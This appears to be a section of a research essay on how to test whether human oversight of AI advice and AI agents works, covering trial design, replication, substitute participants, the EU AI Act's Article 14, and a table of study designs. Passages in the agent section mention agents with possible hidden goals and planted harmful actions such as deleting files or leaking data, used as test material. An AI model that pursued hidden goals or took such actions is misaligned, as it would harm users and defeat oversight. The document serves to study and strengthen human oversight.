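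In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also judged decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. This matters for safety because the best decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does 33 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a person should accept advice only when it is at least 97% likely to be right (33/34). A flat fee gives participants no reason to be that demanding, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what people do when errors cause serious harm.

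Leaving out the AI's error rate can make an experiment more realistic, because real workers often don't know it either. If the workplace leaves out the same information, the experiment can still give a fair estimate of the total effect. But the result does not justify blaming the workers, and it is harder to generalise, because participants who have to guess the goal may guess differently from people with a real job to do. Before paying for training, an organisation could tell a randomly chosen half of its staff the AI's error rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If they then make better decisions than the other half, the problem was at least partly missing information.

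### Mechanism or replication

A claim that an intervention will work elsewhere is about external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and places. There are two views on how to justify such a claim.

On one view, researchers need to know the mechanism behind an effect so they can judge which differences between places matter. If a warning works by making people check the advice, it should work wherever people are able to check it and have the time. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take this view in some of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They ask researchers to state the expected causal pathway before collecting data, and to use interviews, recordings and chat logs to learn how an effect came about. They argue that without a theory, researchers cannot explain a positive result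 or interpret a null one, and have no guide to what they should replicate.

The other view is that researchers should repeat the trial in many settings to see where the effect holds. This avoids the assumptions that make claims about trust fragile, and it can reveal a failure that no theory predicted. Kelly and colleagues also support this view. They advise researchers to call the effect uncertain in a new context until someone has replicated the study or analysed how its result would carry over. They cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate, with effects typically less than half the original size.

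Requiring people to answer before they see the advice seemed to reduce over-reliance when they looked at pictures of meals, but it increased over-reliance when they judged student records. Applying the first result as a general rule would have made the second group worse off. The second experiment showed this without any theory, but it doesn't tell a designer whether to require a first answer for X-rays or loan applications. One idea that does make a prediction is that thinking first helps only when people can find the answer in the case. Researchers could test it by running the same trial on several tasks where people can do that and several where they can't.

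Decisions about oversight interventions should therefore rely mainly on replication, and use evidence about mechanisms to choose where to replicate. The evidence that trust is the mechanism is too weak to justify skipping a new trial. Component experiments are a better guide to where to replicate, because they compare randomly assigned groups. For example, if telling everyone the AI's error rate removes much of an intervention's effect, that would be a reason to repeat the trial among users who already know the system well.

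A general rule needs more support than an average benefit. Suppose five workplaces each run a very large trial, and the warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 16, 12, 10, 8 and 4 points. The average reduction is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16. But the 95% prediction interval for a sixth workplace runs from a reduction of about 24 points to an increase of about 4. Even this interval assumes that the five workplaces are a random sample of those the rule would cover, but in practice they are more likely to be the ones that were keen to take part.

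Published results on reliance vary at least as much. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed 7 as showing that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, 5 as showing the opposite, and 6 as showing no clear effect. The studies tested different interventions, so these counts don't show that any one intervention is unreliable. But they give little support to a rule that simply requires "an explanation" or "a warning".

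When a new trial isn't possible, researchers can adjust the results of an old one to match the people in the new setting. This is called a transport analysis. Suppose a warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points among novices and 4 points among experts. In a sample where 80% are novices, the average reduction is 16.8 points. In a workplace where 10% are novices, the predicted reduction is 5.6 points. The prediction is right only if novices and experts in the workplace respond as they did in the trial, which is doubtful if the workplace also has a different AI, harder cases or less time.

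### Changing models and substitute participants

Researchers who study how people perform with AI already face many of these problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 for the RAND study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The practitioners had run "human uplift" studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Several of these studies tested whether AI could help people do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. Uplift studies are not trials of oversight, but the researchers who run them also have to draw conclusions about a changing technology from a limited group of people.

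One interviewee was planning a study when the AI model began refusing requests it had previously carried out, although its name had not changed. Such a change may make the comparison between participants unfair if it affects only some of them. Even if it affects everyone equally and the comparison is still fair, the result describes a changing system instead of a single model.

An update matters even more to an oversight trial, because it can change how often the AI is wrong and which errors it makes. If the share of wrong advice fell from 2% to 1%, the break-even cost ratio in the earlier example would rise from about 16 to 33. Kelly and co-authors recommend keeping the model version fixed, and Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed version until a study ends. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but users may have switched to another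 version by the time the result appears.

A workplace can reduce this problem by continuing the experiment after the launch. One RAND interviewee pointed out that companies often release new technology in stages anyway, which gives researchers a cheap way to compare people who have it with people who don't. If a lottery decides which teams get a warning first, researchers can fairly compare the early teams with the later ones. The workplace could also leave a small random group without the warning and repeat the comparison after each update, as long as the risk to that group's cases is acceptable.

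The people in a trial can be as hard to hold constant as the model. Interviewees said the same person might get much more out of an AI after six months of practice, so a repeat of the study would not measure the same thing. They also had to use substitutes for the people they wanted to study. One recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and researchers studying terrorism cannot recruit terrorists.

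Trials of AI advice also rely heavily on substitutes, since nearly all of those in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay participants. An effect found in crowd workers could be larger or smaller in professionals. A warning can do little for a radiologist who already catches most errors. But a warning to check the scan can help only people who can read it, so it might work for radiologists and do nothing for crowd workers. Professionals also answer for their mistakes, work under time pressure and see the same message often enough to get used to it.

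Experiments with crowd workers can still rule out designs that nobody notices or understands. Clinics and control rooms should rely on a design only after a trial with the people who work there. Kelly and co-authors ask researchers to define the population they want to learn about, including its expertise and familiarity with AI, and to say where readers should not apply the findings.

They also set a stricter standard of statistical evidence than most published studies meet. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a threshold of p < .005 instead of the usual .05 and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A simple two-group trial needs about 330 to 590 participants for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at that threshold, while the median study discussed in the RAND interviews had 110.

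A strict significance threshold makes sense for deciding what to believe about AI in general, since false claims in a young field can mislead other researchers for years. It is less suitable for deciding whether to show a warning that is easy to add. A hospital that ignores a promising result because p = .03 misses the threshold has still decided to go without the warning. It would do better to compare the likely benefits and drawbacks across the whole confidence interval. Kelly and co-authors partly allow for this by asking researchers to state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

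The RAND interviewees were especially concerned about high-stakes decisions. One complained that people don't distinguish between how well users can do with an AI today and how well they might do after a few years of practice, and warned that a study that finds no danger along one route does not rule out danger along others. Paskov and co-authors conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. For oversight, this might mean a component experiment online, a trial with professionals and a longer trial at work. Agreement between them would be reassuring only if they don't share a flaw, such as an unrealistically high error rate.

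### From single answers to AI agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who judge one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent works in many steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, and it may ask a person to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that this makes oversight much harder. The person has to follow the agent's plan, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to, all while doing their own work. Agents produce information faster than people can read it, and people who get a stream of approval requests may stop paying attention to what they approve.

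Acceptance rates for single answers do not apply to tasks in which people approve each step. If people rejected 10% of harmless steps, the same rate at which they rejected correct advice in the earlier example, then 99.5% of harmless 50-step tasks would be interrupted needlessly at least once. Users would probably stop reading the approval requests or turn them off.

A long task can also give people several chances to notice a problem. Suppose a harmful plan includes five suspicious steps, and a person approves each of them 60% of the time. If the five decisions are independent, the person approves the whole plan only 8% of the time. But if someone who has accepted the plan then approves every later step, that figure could be as high as 60%. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described, which suggests that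 the decisions are far from independent. An experiment that shows each person only one step cannot distinguish these cases.

A trial of agent oversight should therefore randomise the intervention across whole tasks or whole people, and measure whether someone stops a harmful action before it takes effect. It should also record how often people interrupt harmless work and how much time they lose. Researchers can run the agent in a closed test environment, with planted attempts to delete files or leak data. Xu and colleagues' deception items are a step towards this because they concern agents with a possible hidden goal. However, they involve judging a finished record, which is easier than deciding when to interrupt an agent that is still working.

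Mitchell and co-authors recommend adding pauses at important points, training people to notice their own fatigue, and rotating them between roles. These proposals are sensible, but someone still needs to measure the total effect of each on agent supervision. A pause might restore attention, or people might click through it out of habit. An organisation with many teams could measure the effect of the pause or the rotation by introducing it to its teams in random order.

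### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

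These obligations do not apply yet, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late.

Article 14 does not require experimental evidence that oversight works, such as a randomised trial. Its wording also mixes outcomes with possible mediators. Effective oversight is an outcome that a trial could measure, but awareness of over-reliance is a state of mind that may change without changing behaviour. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about a flattering chatbot lowered trust without reliably changing the chatbot's influence. A provider could likewise make overseers fully aware of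 automation bias without reducing the number of errors they accept.

Standards could fill this gap, because a system that follows an official harmonised standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on how providers manage quality. No harmonised standard covered human oversight or required a trial of it. The German edition of a draft standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN's summary of the draft lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, but does not mention experiments.

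Requiring a trial for every high-risk system would be expensive, and small providers might have too few users to learn much from one. A standard could require evidence in proportion to the risk, as Article 14 does for oversight measures. For a low-stakes system, results from similar products might be enough. Where a missed error could kill someone, the provider could have to show how often trained overseers catch planted errors of the most dangerous kinds.

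### Matching the design to the decision

The table lists the least demanding design that could support each kind of claim. Every claim requires random assignment except an estimate of a miss rate, which needs only a representative set of errors and overseers.

| Claim | Minimum design | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reduces accepted errors here | Trial with the actual system and staff that keeps everyone in their assigned group and counts responses to right and wrong advice | Keep or drop the warning in this setting, given the real error rate and the cost of each mistake |
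| The warning still works after months of use | Trial that assigns people to long-term schedules with and without it | Make the warning permanent |
| The wording matters, not just the pause | Component experiment with a neutral message and a separate delay | Choose which parts to keep in a redesign |
| Lowering trust reduces over-reliance | Several manipulations of trust with different side effects, all with the same advice | Look for other ways to lower trust, then test them |
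| Staff use the advice badly | Trial in which they know the AI's accuracy and the cost of each mistake, compared with the best possible decisions | Train their judgement instead of giving them more information |
| The warning will work with another system or in another workplace | New trial there, or consistent results from several similar settings | Move the warning |
| The warning works in general | Trials across settings that differ in task, expertise, AI system and error rate | Write a general rule, with exceptions where the effect fails |
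| Overseers miss fewer than about 1% of a certain kind of error | At least 300 independent, realistic errors of that kind, with no misses | Rely on people to catch that kind of error, if a 1% miss rate is tolerable |
| Overseers stop more harmful agent actions | Trial of whole tasks with planted harmful actions, counting needless interruptions too | Adopt the intervention for supervising that agent |
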